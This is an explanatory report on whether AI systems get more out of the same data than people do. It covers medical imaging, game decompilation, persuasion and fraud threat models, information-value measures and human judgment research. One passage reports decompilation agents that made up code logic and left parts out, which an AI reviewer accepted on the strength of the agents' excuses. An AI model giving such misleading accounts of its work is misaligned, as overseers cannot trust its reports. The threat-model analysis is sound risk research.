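# When AI gets more out of the same information than people do

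## What does it mean to use information that humans cannot use?

Some AI systems may be dangerous because they get more out of information than people do. Suppose a person and an AI system receive the same file about a stranger, and each tries to talk the stranger into something. The file barely helps the person but makes the AI system more persuasive. If this happens often, AI systems can do considerable harm with files that did little harm when only people used them.

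The claim mostly concerns language models, which are AI systems that learn from text and can write, converse and, given tools such as a web browser, take actions. People who study the risks of these systems write threat models, which describe who could cause which harm, by what route, and what limits them. A threat model for telephone fraud might name a criminal gang, the calls it makes, and the number of callers it can afford to pay. When an AI system is involved, the obvious question is how skilled it is. The claim about information adds the question of how much the system's success depends on what it knows about the target.

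Two terms help separate these questions. Raw skill is how well an agent, human or machine, does a task without any data about the particular target or case. Information gain is the agent's result with a given body of data minus its result without it. For example, a fundraiser named Ana might persuade 20% of strangers when she knows nothing about them and 26% after reading a file on each. Her information gain is 6 percentage points. If another fundraiser, Ben, persuades 40% with or without the files, he has much more raw skill than Ana but no information gain.

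Researchers can refine this measure, for instance by asking how much of the best attainable gain an agent achieves. But before measuring anything, they need to specify what "cannot" means. A person may get nothing from a file because the useful signal in it is invisible to human eyes, because they can see every fact but have no time to put them together, or because the work is possible but costs more than anyone will pay.

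### Signals that people cannot perceive

The clearest example comes from medicine and involves models that process images, not text. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard image-recognition models to predict whether patients had described themselves as Black, White or Asian. The only inputs were images: chest X-rays from three large collections and, for a simpler choice between Black and White, CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck.

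The researchers scored the models by AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient from a group above a random patient from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On X-rays, the models scored between 0.91 and 0.99. They also performed well on X-rays from hospitals they hadn't been trained on. For example, a model trained on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital scored 0.98 at identifying Black patients in X-rays from Emory University in Atlanta.

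Gichoya and colleagues then tested whether the models were picking up body build, or diseases that are more common in one group. Body-mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, and the list of diagnoses gave 0.61 at best. A statistical model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. The image models still performed well even after the researchers filtered out the large shapes and left only fine texture, to the point that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were looking at an X-ray.

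The evidence about humans in this comparison is weaker than the evidence about the models. The paper's main text doesn't describe a test in which doctors and models guessed from the same images. It relies instead on a "widely held, but tacit, belief among radiologists" that the task is almost impossible. That belief is probably right about today's radiologists, but no radiologist trains for this task, while the models were trained on labelled X-rays from tens of thousands of patients.

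People can learn to use some information that they at first seem unable to perceive. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* showed that this also works for patients with diabetic eye disease. Ophthalmologists without training in the task do no better than chance, but when one team taught 26 ophthalmologists which features to look for, their scores rose sharply.

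Researchers also disagree about what the X-ray models detect. Gichoya and colleagues doubted that scanner settings or hospital routines could explain the result, because the models worked across hospitals and because all patients in two of the collections had gone through the same locations and procedures. Later work attributes more of the result to those settings. Sutariya and Petersen's *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites a finding that a model can identify race from only the greyscale histogram, a count of how many pixels have each shade. It also cites evidence that technical choices, such as the position in which staff take the X-ray, contribute heavily. *RadDiff* (2026) compared X-rays of White and Asian patients and concluded that non-biological differences largely drive the models' success. The result also does not extend to every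 kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reported that models using ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex well but could not match the X-ray results for race.

It matters little here whether the signal comes from the patient's body or from the scanner, since either way the model finds it in the file and the doctor looking at the same file does not. The origin matters more for how well the ability generalizes, because a signal that comes from scanner settings may vanish when a hospital changes them.

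The gap also weakens human oversight, because a human reviewer cannot catch errors that are invisible to people. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Reading Race*, an early version of the same study, that if a model secretly used race to misdiagnose Black patients, radiologists could not tell "using the same data the model has access to".

### Facts that people cannot combine in time

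Suppose a debater receives a one-page briefing on an opponent's age, education, job and politics, and then has three minutes to write a reply to the opponent's argument. The page is easy to read, but it is hard to decide which facts bear on the argument, guess what would move a person of that description, and put it into words. Typing for the full three minutes at an ordinary forty words a minute produces 120 words and leaves no time to think. A sensible debater may well ignore the briefing and just answer the argument.

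A language model can read the page and draft the reply in seconds. Researchers have put people and OpenAI's model GPT-4 in nearly this position.

The obstacle here is time. A good debater who got the briefing the night before might use it as well as any machine, much as a barrister prepares for a particular judge. So if people gain nothing from a briefing in three minutes, we learn something about phone calls, live chats and haggling, but less about letters, which allow more time. We also don't learn that a machine would gain anything, because the briefing may be useless. Knowing that an opponent is 43 and went to university might not help anybody change that opponent's mind about nuclear power, however fast they read.

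### Work that people cannot afford

Programmers write a video game as source code, which is text that other programmers can read. A program called a compiler turns it into the machine code that ships to customers. Almost all customers therefore have only the machine code. Hobbyists reconstruct source code from it, which is called decompilation, to fix old games, run them on new machines or find tricks for finishing them faster. In the strictest form, matching decompilation, they revise their source code until the original compiler turns it into exactly the bytes that the publisher shipped.

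Reverse-engineering used to take volunteers "years for any moderately-sized game", even with several active contributors, according to the pseudonymous administrator of decomp.dev, a website that tracked such projects (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). On October 15, 2026, the administrator announced that the site was closing. Recent models had sped up the work so much that the administrator could no longer keep track of which projects people were leading. Newcomers with an AI subscription were taking volunteers' unfinished code and racing them to a release.

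*Decompiling a Nintendo 64 Game in 84 Days* (Lewis, 2026) is a careful first-hand account of rebuilding the game *Snowboard Kids* with AI agents, models that carry out long tasks largely on their own. The work took 84 days, while the game's sequel had taken 596, but it is unclear how much of the difference is due to AI. Lewis had nearly two years of practice before starting, and the game was smaller, with 2,145 functions (the units of code to rebuild) against 2,995. Human experts, who were better than both the agents and Lewis at predicting the quirks of an obscure old compiler, also had to step in on about 4.8% of the changes that produced a match. Lewis also points to a skilled human team that rebuilt a roughly comparable game, *Pilotwings 64*, in 74 days.

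That last figure shows that "cannot" here means a shortage of skilled volunteers. People can do the work, sometimes faster than a hobbyist with agents, but very few are both good at it and willing to give up their evenings. Even the recent AI successes rely on the work of those few. According to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, many of those successes complete projects on which volunteers had already spent five or six years.

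The machine labour was also neither free nor reliable. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes three months of work by agents rebuilding a first-person shooter, which Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.) After a month the agents had worked through about 80% of the game. It started up, its maps loaded and the new code was pleasant to read, but the code was wrong. The agents had made up some of the logic and left out other parts, and an AI reviewer had accepted the excuses in their comments. Heumann concluded that the agents needed an automatic pass-or-fail test that compared each rebuilt function with the original. By October, 83% of the functions matched the original byte for byte, according to Tom's Hardware.

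This example may not carry over to crime or politics. An agent rebuilding a game can fail many times and lose only tokens, because it can always check its work against the original. An agent trying to deceive or persuade a person can learn only from that person's reactions, and it loses that feedback if the person becomes suspicious and hangs up.

### Why the kind of "cannot" matters

Reading race from an X-ray was a new ability. A hospital that shared X-rays without names could reasonably have assumed that they did not reveal race, since no expert knew how to see it. Rebuilding a game's source code, by contrast, was already possible but came to require much less effort. Everyone in the field knew that someone with enough patience could work out the code from the finished program, but most games were safe because few people had that patience.

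If AI gives attackers a new ability, whoever writes the threat model has to find out what the data contain, and a list of past abuses will be of little help. If AI makes an existing ability cheaper, past abuses are the best guide available. The writer can look at what well-funded attackers already do to a few valuable targets and ask what happens when anyone can do it to everybody. If a private investigator charges $500 to compile a dossier on someone, a thief will order dossiers only on people from whom he expects to take more than $500. If a machine does the job for 50 cents, nearly everyone with a bank account is worth targeting, even if the dossier is no better than the investigator's.

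Some information is beyond people only because they lack the time to work through it. Anyone who can prepare in advance has long been able to use such information, but using it during a live conversation is new. Delay may be a defence here, since a customer who says "I'll call you back tomorrow" takes away part of the machine's advantage.

When AI only reduces the work needed to use information, people can use that information too, so these cases don't literally fit this heading. A threat model should still include them and record them as a reduction in work, because leaving them out would miss many of the people whom easier attacks newly put at risk. In experiments that give people and AI the same data, the result also depends on how long the people get. The AI system easily beats one volunteer who has an afternoon with a game's machine code, but there may be no gap if a skilled team has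 74 days.

### Where the worry applies

People worry about AI in tasks where success depends on another person, data about that person exist, and human operators have mostly lacked the time or money to use the data. Old video games are not among these tasks.

Persuasion is the most familiar example. A political campaign may have a file on every voter but still send them all the same letter, because it cannot pay anyone to write a million different ones. Fitting a message to what the sender knows about the recipient is called personalisation, and campaigners call it microtargeting when they do it for many people or small groups. A language model could write the million letters. It could also hold a million conversations, in which it would have to use each voter's file while replying.

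Profiling means inferring facts about a person from traces they have left, such as forum posts, race results or a photograph of a street. Most people are protected by what lawyers call practical obscurity, which means that facts about them are available but take too much work to find and combine. AI could end that protection by doing the work cheaply. A model might also notice patterns in someone's writing that no human reader would, which would make the threat a new ability as well as a cheaper version of an existing one.

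A profile is useful to criminals. Much fraud relies on social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving up money, access or secrets. A message that mentions the victim's real employer and last week's trip is more believable than one that begins "Dear customer". Finding those details by hand takes time, so criminals have reason to save the effort for wealthy targets.

In negotiation, the valuable fact is usually the other side's reservation price, the worst price they would accept. A buyer who knows that the seller would take $9,000 has little reason to offer $10,000. People have to guess this number from hints, such as a hurried reply or an odd concession, while also bargaining. An AI system that read the hints better could take most of the benefit from a deal without lying.

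An AI system doesn't need the file to be dangerous in any of these areas. A machine that calls ten thousand people without tiring will find some who pay, even if it knows nothing about any of them. It would be relying on skill and low cost alone, like Ben without access to the filing cabinet.

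## How can one measure how well an agent uses information?

To find out whether an AI system succeeds because of the data it was given or because of its general skill, researchers need to test both the AI and people with and without the data. This two-by-two design has four groups: humans without data, humans with data, AI without data and AI with data. The key result is the difference between the humans' information gain, which is how much the data improves their performance, and the AI's. This report calls any experiment that gives humans and AI the same data a same-data comparison, and the full version includes all four groups.

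Suppose a human persuades 20% of strangers without data and 21% with it. With the same data, AI system A goes from 20% to 26%, and AI system B goes from 30% to 31%. Suppose too that an ideal user of the data would add 10 percentage points to any of these starting rates. Information-use efficiency is the share of that best attainable gain that an agent achieves.

| Agent | Without data | With data | Information gain | Information-use efficiency |
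|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 20% | 21% | 1 point | 10% |
| AI system A | 20% | 26% | 6 points | 60% |
| AI system B | 30% | 31% | 1 point | 10% |

B is the best persuader in the table, but it uses the data no better than the human does. Without the file, B would lose one percentage point and still persuade 30%. Only A fits the worry that machines get more out of the same information than people do.

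An experiment that leaves out the two groups without data would show B beating the human by 31% to 21% when both have the file, and would wrongly suggest that B uses the file better. Testing only the AI, with and without data, is not enough either, because A's gain of 6 points would be unremarkable if people gained 6 points too.

The full design needs many listeners, which helps explain why researchers might skip it. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), distinguishing A's 26% from the human's 21% takes about 1,100 listeners per group, or 2,250 in all. Showing that A's gain is 5 points larger than the human's takes about 2,100 listeners in each of four groups, or 8,500 in all.

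### What data are worth to an ideal user

The 10 points in this example are invented. When a problem is simple enough, decision theory offers a way to calculate the real figure. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, start from an ideal decision-maker who knows how the data relate to the outcome, updates the probabilities correctly on seeing a signal, and picks the option with the best expected payoff. A signal, V, can be any piece of data. R(V) is the ideal decision-maker's expected payoff after seeing V, and R(no signal) is the expected payoff without it. The value of the information is the difference:

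value of V = R(V) − R(no signal)

*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a manager must decide each evening whether to salt a parking lot. The manager loses 100 points if an unsalted lot freezes and 10 points if a salted lot doesn't. The lot freezes on 7.96% of nights. Without a forecast, the best policy is never to salt, which loses 7.96 points a night on average. A forecast tells the manager that tonight's chance of freezing is 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%, each equally often. An ideal manager salts when the chance is 10.6% or 15.9%, and loses an average of 5.69 points a night. The forecast is therefore worth 2.27 points a night.

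No real manager with the same forecast can do better than this on average. The value also can't be negative, because an ideal decision-maker can always ignore a signal. But an informative signal can make a real person's decisions worse if they combine it badly with what they already know, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows.

Wu and colleagues score real agents by how much they earn above R(no signal), divided by the value of the information. A manager who loses 6.83 points a night captures about half the value of the forecast. This score is close to information-use efficiency, but it uses the ideal decision-maker's starting point for everyone rather than each agent's own. Without a forecast, a nervous manager might salt every night and lose 9.20 points, then lose 7.96 with one. The forecast helped, yet this manager scores zero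 because an ideal manager could lose 7.96 without it. The stricter starting point makes sense when an experiment has no group without data, because anyone who beats it must have got something from the forecast. When all four groups are available, each agent's own starting point is better.

### What an agent's decisions leave unused

An agent's payoff doesn't always show how much the agent noticed. A manager who reads the forecast backwards and salts on the two safest nights loses about 11.5 points a night, which is worse than ignoring the forecast. But a colleague who knew about the mistake could do the opposite every time and lose only 5.69. The manager's decisions contain everything useful in the forecast, even though the manager acts on it badly.

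Guo and colleagues build their main measure on this idea. If an agent uses some information, its decisions should vary with that information. So they hand the agent's decisions, D, to the ideal decision-maker as though they were a signal, and calculate R(D). Then they hand over D together with V. The difference is the value that the agent's decisions leave unused:

unused value of V = R(D and V) − R(D)

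The unused value is zero for the manager who reads the forecast upside down. For a manager who never salts, it is the full 2.27 points, because decisions that never change contain no information. A small unused value can mean either that the agent already used the signal or that the signal was worthless.

Testing signals one at a time can also mislead. If a prize depends on whether two hidden coins match, seeing one coin doesn't help, but seeing both shows whether they match. Similarly, a fraudster might learn little from a person's job or home town alone, but be able to identify the person from the two together. Guo and colleagues deal with this by averaging a signal's contribution over the combinations in which it could appear.

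### An application to deepfakes

Guo and colleagues tried the method on deepfakes, videos altered by a neural network, often by swapping in another face. The data came from *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021). Participants watched short videos one at a time, knowing that half were fake, and moved a slider to show how confident they were that each was fake or real. They then saw the prediction of an AI model that had won a contest among 2,116 teams, and could move the slider again. The data therefore included the AI's predictions and people's decisions before and after seeing them.

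Guo and colleagues used the Brier score as the payoff. They coded a fake video as 1 and a real one as 0, and the score is 1 minus the squared difference between that value and the stated probability that the video is fake. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.75, which is R(no signal). To find the best attainable score, they combined all three sets of decisions with seven features that the original team had labelled by hand, such as blur, darkness and whether a face flickered.

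The AI's predictions carried about 65% of the available information value, and the human decisions carried about 15%. Decisions by humans who had seen the AI's prediction carried about 30%, although these participants could have matched the AI's 65% by copying it.

These percentages measure how much information decisions contain, not the payoff anyone earned. An overconfident participant might have a terrible Brier score and still make informative decisions, because the ideal decision-maker corrects for the overconfidence. The percentages are not accuracy rates either, although by coincidence the AI model was also correct on about 65% of the 4,000 videos in its original contest. It was correct on about 80% of the 50 contest videos that Groh and colleagues sampled for this experiment, and the participants they recruited were correct in 66% of attempts.

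The arithmetic of the Brier score partly explains why a lead of 80% to 66% in accuracy sounds much smaller than a lead of 65% to 15%. Suppose someone answers only "real" or "fake" and is right with probability *p* whether the item is real or fake. An ideal decision-maker who hears the answers gains (*p* − 0.5)² over always saying 50%. Because the gain grows with the square of the distance from 50% accuracy, it is 0.026 for someone who is right 66% of the time and 0.09 for someone who is right 80% of the time, about three and a half times as much.

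The 100% mark is also based only on the seven features and the decisions, not on the videos themselves. If the videos contain clues that the participants, the AI and the labels all missed, every share is too high.

The method is more useful for finding which clues an agent missed. Knowing whether a face flickered would have improved the human decisions more than the AI's, so the participants had mostly overlooked a clue that the AI's predictions already reflected. But the human decisions reflected another clue, whether the video showed a person with dark skin, more than the AI's predictions did.

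The result is weak evidence of whether people or AI are better at spotting deepfakes today. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 AI detectors. On a standard set of videos, people averaged 74% accuracy and the detectors 61%. On videos that volunteers had recorded at home, the figures were 78% and 54%. The type of material also matters. In *Is this real?*, an AI model beat people at judging still images of faces, but people beat a different model at judging videos.

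### Information that depends on the observer

The ideal decision-maker in these calculations has unlimited time and computing power. Classical information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, makes the same assumption. Its central measure, mutual information, is the number of bits by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Amin and colleagues note that the decision-theoretic value of a signal equals its mutual information with the outcome when the payoff is a particular logarithmic score.

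Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* with an army that intercepts its opponent's encrypted messages. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. Decrypting them adds no information, because a theorem of Shannon's theory shows that processing data cannot create information. On this view, a file contains the same amount of information whoever reads it, so the theory cannot describe an AI system as getting more out of it than a person does.

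Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to an observer. Their V is not a signal but the set of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. The observer's uncertainty about an outcome Y, written H_V(Y), is the average surprise under the best rule in that set, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule gave to what actually happened. H_V(Y | X) is the same quantity when the observer can also see the data X. Predictive V-information is the difference:

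I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Suppose an enemy will attack at dawn or at dusk, with equal probability, and an army has intercepted the encrypted order. Before seeing the order, every analyst has one bit of uncertainty about the time of the attack. The order contains one bit of usable information for an analyst who can decrypt it, because decrypting it removes all of that uncertainty. It contains none for an analyst who can't, but decrypting it for that analyst would create usable information. If the set of rules an analyst can apply to the message includes every possible rule, this measure equals Shannon's.

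V-information is an average over many cases, and it is never negative because the definition lets an observer ignore the data. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version of the measure for single cases, which is negative when the model would have predicted better without the input. For example, a file that helps a persuader with most people could lead to a worse prediction about someone whose job and age suggest the wrong politics.

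By this measure, chest X-rays contain a lot of usable information about race for a trained image model and apparently very little for radiologists. But nobody can write down all the prediction rules a person could use. Researchers can only observe how well people do, which may be worse than they could learn to do. Comparing two AI models is much easier, because researchers can train each one with and without the data and measure how well it predicts.

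*Epiplexity* is a newer measure that also depends on the observer. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use it in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* to measure how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. They consider every program that models the data within a set time limit and pick the one that minimises the program's length plus the average number of bits needed to record the data with its help. The length of that program is the epiplexity, and the remaining bits are the part that looks random to the observer.

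A string that repeats 01 has low epiplexity because a very short program describes it. Pure noise also has low epiplexity because it has no pattern to learn, but it leaves many unpredictable bits. A secure pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short secret number into a long string. By Shannon's measure, a million-bit string made from a 256-bit secret contains at most 256 bits of information. But for an observer with realistic computing power who doesn't know the secret, the string behaves like a million bits of noise, with almost nothing to learn.

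Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from how a neural network's errors fall during training, and they propose it as a guide to choosing training data. It isn't tied to any particular task, so it is less useful for judging how dangerous a file is. A million stolen emails could have high epiplexity because a model can learn a lot about English from them, whether or not they would help a fraudster empty a bank account. V-information with a stated outcome, or the change in the fraudster's success rate, measures that danger more directly.

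### What can go wrong

The best attainable result is usually unknown. For example, nobody can calculate the best way to talk a particular stranger out of their opinion on nuclear power. The parking lot is an exception because its designers chose all the probabilities, and some games are exceptions too. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compared 50 people and a range of language models with an optimal player whose moves a computer could calculate.

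Researchers can instead train a statistical model on the data and treat it as the ideal user, but then the result depends on the model they choose. Guo and colleagues did this for chest X-rays and a heart condition. They estimated the value of the images at 0.086 with linear regression, 0.108 with a method that combines many decision trees, and 0.076 with a neural network. An agent with a gain of 0.05 would therefore have an efficiency of 58%, 46% or 66%, depending on the estimate. Comparisons between agents are more reliable because the ratio of their efficiencies doesn't depend on the ideal gain. If the ideal gain in the persuasion example were 20 points instead of 10, all the efficiencies would halve, but A would still be six times as efficient as the human.

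It is also hard to say what counts as the same data. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) argues that when a study can't fully explain to participants how its data arise, the ideal user should know only what the study conveys, such as a set of labelled examples. Comparisons with AI seldom come close to that standard. A same-data comparison gives the AI and the people the same file but doesn't equalize their background knowledge. The X-ray models, for instance, had trained for their task and the radiologists had not.

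Human scores can depend heavily on what people are told, how they are trained, and whether their answers are combined. In *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), people who didn't know to look for deepfakes classified videos correctly 51% of the time, compared with 66% for people in earlier work who did know. The two groups watched different videos, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap. Training mattered a great deal for the ophthalmologists judging retinas, but in *Warning*, a study of fake speech, hearing examples of fakes beforehand raised listeners' AUC only from 0.74 to 0.76. Averaging the answers of many listeners raised it to about 0.95.

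More time doesn't necessarily help either. In a separate deepfake experiment, Groh and colleagues gave some randomly chosen participants extra time to reflect and found no significant effect. We can infer little from this about slower tasks, such as writing a persuasive reply.

How well people use information can depend on how much they are paid to use it, which is easy to overlook. Wu and colleagues calculated what participants would earn in the parking-lot task if each decision paid $1 plus one cent per point. An ideal participant would earn 92 cents per decision without looking at the forecast and 94.3 cents by using it perfectly. Ignoring the forecast costs only 2.3 cents per decision, so a participant who does so may just be saving effort. A criminal who stands to make thousands of dollars from a file has much more reason to read it.

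Even with perfect data from all four groups, the choice of scale can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a file raises a human's success rate from 10% to 15% and an AI's from 50% to 60%. The AI gains more in percentage points, 10 against the human's 5. But the human gains slightly more if the gain is measured as a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The human's odds rise from 0.111 to 0.176, a ratio of 1.59, while the AI's rise from 1 to 1.5, a ratio of 1.50.

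Both scales are valid. With the file, the AI succeeds against 100 more of every 1,000 targets and the human against 50 more, so percentage points are the right scale for counting victims. Odds may be fairer for comparing how much each agent learned from the file, since an agent that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move in percentage points.

The choice of ideal raises the same difficulty. The example with systems A and B assumed that perfect use of the data would add 10 points to anyone's result. Suppose instead that it would bring every agent to the same ceiling of 40%. The human would then have gained 1 of 20 available points, or 5%, and B would have gained 1 of 10, or 10%. B now looks twice as efficient as the human, even though neither result has changed. Readers can't see the effect of this choice from efficiency scores alone, but they can calculate the scores both ways if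 a study publishes all four success rates.

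## Why do people often gain little from extra information?

Decades before language models existed, psychologists gave people more and more facts about a case and recorded how their answers changed. People's accuracy often hardly changed, though they grew steadily more confident.

In 1965 Stuart Oskamp asked eight clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and six undergraduates to read the case of "Joseph Kidd", a 29-year-old war veteran. The file came in four parts, covering his current job, his childhood, his school and college years, and his time in the army and after. After each part the readers answered the same 25 questions about Kidd's personality and estimated their chance of being right. Each question had five possible answers, so guessing would score about 20%. Plous reports in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* that after the first part the readers got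 26% right and were 33% confident on average. By the end they were 53% confident but got only 28% right. The psychologists did no better than the students.

Slovic's 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, described a similar experiment with eight expert handicappers, who predict horse races from the horses' records. Each handicapper looked at a list of 88 variables, such as the jockey's record and the weight the horse would carry, and chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 he would most like to have. He then predicted 40 past races four times each, with more variables each time. The CIA's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999) explains that the researchers had disguised the data so that nobody could recognise a horse. Each race had ten horses, and with five variables the handicappers picked the winner 17% of the time and expected to pick it 19% of the time. With 40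 variables they still picked 17% of winners, but their confidence had risen above 30%, according to Collins's *Additional information*.

Neither experiment proves that people wasted good information. The later parts of Kidd's file may not have contained the answers to the questions. The handicappers chose their favourite variables first, so the other 35 were likely to add less. The sample was also small. Eight people each predicted 40 races, which gives 320 predictions at each level and a margin of error of roughly four percentage points either way. The average also doesn't show that two handicappers improved while three got worse.

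Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, found the same pattern in three further studies, one with college football experts. Confidence rose more than accuracy, and the researchers suggest that people don't allow for the mental limits that keep them from using extra facts well.

People can learn quickly from the right kind of information, though. Fischhoff and Slovic (1978), in *A Little Learning*, gave people five minutes to study ten samples of handwriting, half by Americans and half by Europeans. They had picked samples they thought nobody could tell apart. People who studied unlabelled samples then classified 53% of ten new ones correctly, compared with 77% for people whose samples were labelled. With eight labelled cases of stomach ulcers, accuracy at telling malignant ulcers from benign ones rose from 59% to 76%. Labels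 helped much less with share prices (44% to 49%) and horse races (39% to 42%), where both groups did worse than chance.

A label, which records how a case ended, shows what the other facts about the case mean, whereas a longer file only adds facts. This affects comparisons between people and machines, because a statistical model normally learns from thousands of labelled cases before anyone tests it. An expert may have seen thousands of cases too, but often never finds out how they ended.

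### How extra facts go to waste

One reason is limited attention. In an experiment described in the CIA chapter, stock-market analysts predicted the long-term growth of 50 securities, then explained how much weight they had given each variable. A formula fitted to their predictions described their method more accurately than their own explanations did. In studies of this kind, experts tend to believe they use many facts when a few account for most of their judgments. They may remember considering every fact at some point and not notice that they rarely consider more than one or two at once.

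The same problem may affect professionals who use AI tools. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) studied financial analysts who adopted an AI platform that gave them more information. Their reports remained informative, but their forecasts became less accurate, which the study attributes mainly to the difficulty of processing so much material. A statistical model did slightly better than the analysts, although the study notes that it may have benefited from information about the future.

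People also weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next. The handicappers in Slovic's experiment judged some races twice, and their rankings changed. The changes were larger when the handicappers had more variables, according to an extract from the talk quoted in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020).

Researchers can estimate how much accuracy this inconsistency takes away by fitting a simple formula to an expert's past judgments and applying it to new cases. The formula uses only information the expert also has, but it applies the same weights every time. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that such formulas were more accurate than the people they imitated. Dawes later gave figures in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*. When judges predicted the grades of graduate students at the University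 of Illinois, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Formulas that imitated the judges reached 0.50. Formulas with random weights, set in the right direction for each variable, reached 0.51, and one that weighted every variable equally reached 0.60. So the judges knew which facts mattered and in which direction, but lost most of the benefit when they combined them.

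Another mistake is to count overlapping facts as separate evidence. Suppose a company's sales are equally likely to rise or fall, and two analysts, who are each right 80% of the time, both predict a rise. If they worked independently, the odds of a rise are 16 to 1, or about 94%. If they both repeated the same press release, the second prediction adds no information and the chance is still 80%. A person who treats the two predictions as independent in that case will be 94% confident instead of 80%.

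Weak facts can also dilute strong ones. Suppose one fact has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, and three others are unrelated to the outcome and to each other. Someone who gives all four equal weight will make predictions that have a correlation of only 0.25 with the outcome. *The Dilution Effect* (Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley, 1981) found a similar pattern in people's judgments. Their predictions about a person were less extreme when they had irrelevant details along with a useful fact.

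Extra information sometimes makes people's judgments worse. In *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), people predicting basketball games became less accurate when they learned the teams' names, because they relied less on the statistics and bet on teams they had heard of. In an experiment with real bets, fans who knew the names earned less money but still believed the names had helped.

### Experts against formulas

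If these are the reasons people waste information, a formula with the same facts should often do better, since fatigue doesn't affect it and its weights don't change. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts combining facts by judgment ("clinical" prediction) with a fixed rule for combining them ("statistical" prediction). The studies covered questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a patient would respond to treatment. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the experts or better.

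*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6% to 16%, with little difference in the rest. The experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, even though an interview should have given them extra information.

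Most such studies have no group without data, but this matters less for prediction than for persuasion. Without a file on a particular prisoner, neither an expert nor a formula can do better than assume the average rate of parole violation. Both would predict about equally well without the file, so whichever predicts better with it has probably gained more from it. A persuader, by contrast, can be very good without knowing anything about the listener.

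The strongest modern example comes from bail decisions in New York City, where judges decide whether to jail people or release them until their next court date. State law told judges to consider the risk that a defendant would not come back to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model to predict this risk from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. The judges had all the information the model used and more, including what they could observe by seeing the defendant in person.

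The model's predictions revealed large errors in judges' decisions. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released then failed to appear. In a simulation, jailing people in order of predicted risk cut failures to appear by 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by 41.9% without increasing failures to appear.

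Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. To get around this, the researchers used the fact that cases reach strict and lenient judges more or less at random. They took the people whom lenient judges had released and used the model to select which of them to jail, until it was as strict as the stricter judges. The outcomes of everyone still free were known, so the researchers could compare the model fairly with the stricter judges, and the model did better. The citywide figures also depend on the assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records.

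To test whether judges were right to depart from the record because of what they saw in court, Kleinberg and colleagues trained another model to imitate the judges' decisions using only the record. Decisions based on this imitation produced better results than the judges' own. Whatever else influenced the judges, such as a defendant's manner or their own mood, therefore did more harm than good on average. The judges may also have cared about things other than court attendance, so some of the gap could come from different aims rather than wasted information.

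### What fund managers missed in public data

Bail judges decide each case in minutes, but mutual fund managers, who invest other people's pooled savings, have months, well-paid staff and a strong reason to use every available fact. DeHaan, Lee, Liu and Noh (2025) tested how much public information these managers had left unused in *The Shadow Price of "Public" Information*. They built a model that used only public data to adjust the portfolios of 3,337 American funds between 1990 and 2020.

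The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is trained on a different random part of the data and sorts shares by a series of questions, such as "Is this company small?" and "Are its shares heavily traded?" The researchers supplied 170 variables, ranging from interest rates and credit ratings to the tone of companies' conference calls. They started with data from 1980 to 1990 and retrained the model every year on all the data up to that point, according to CXO Advisory's *“Hire” an AI Analyst?* (2025).

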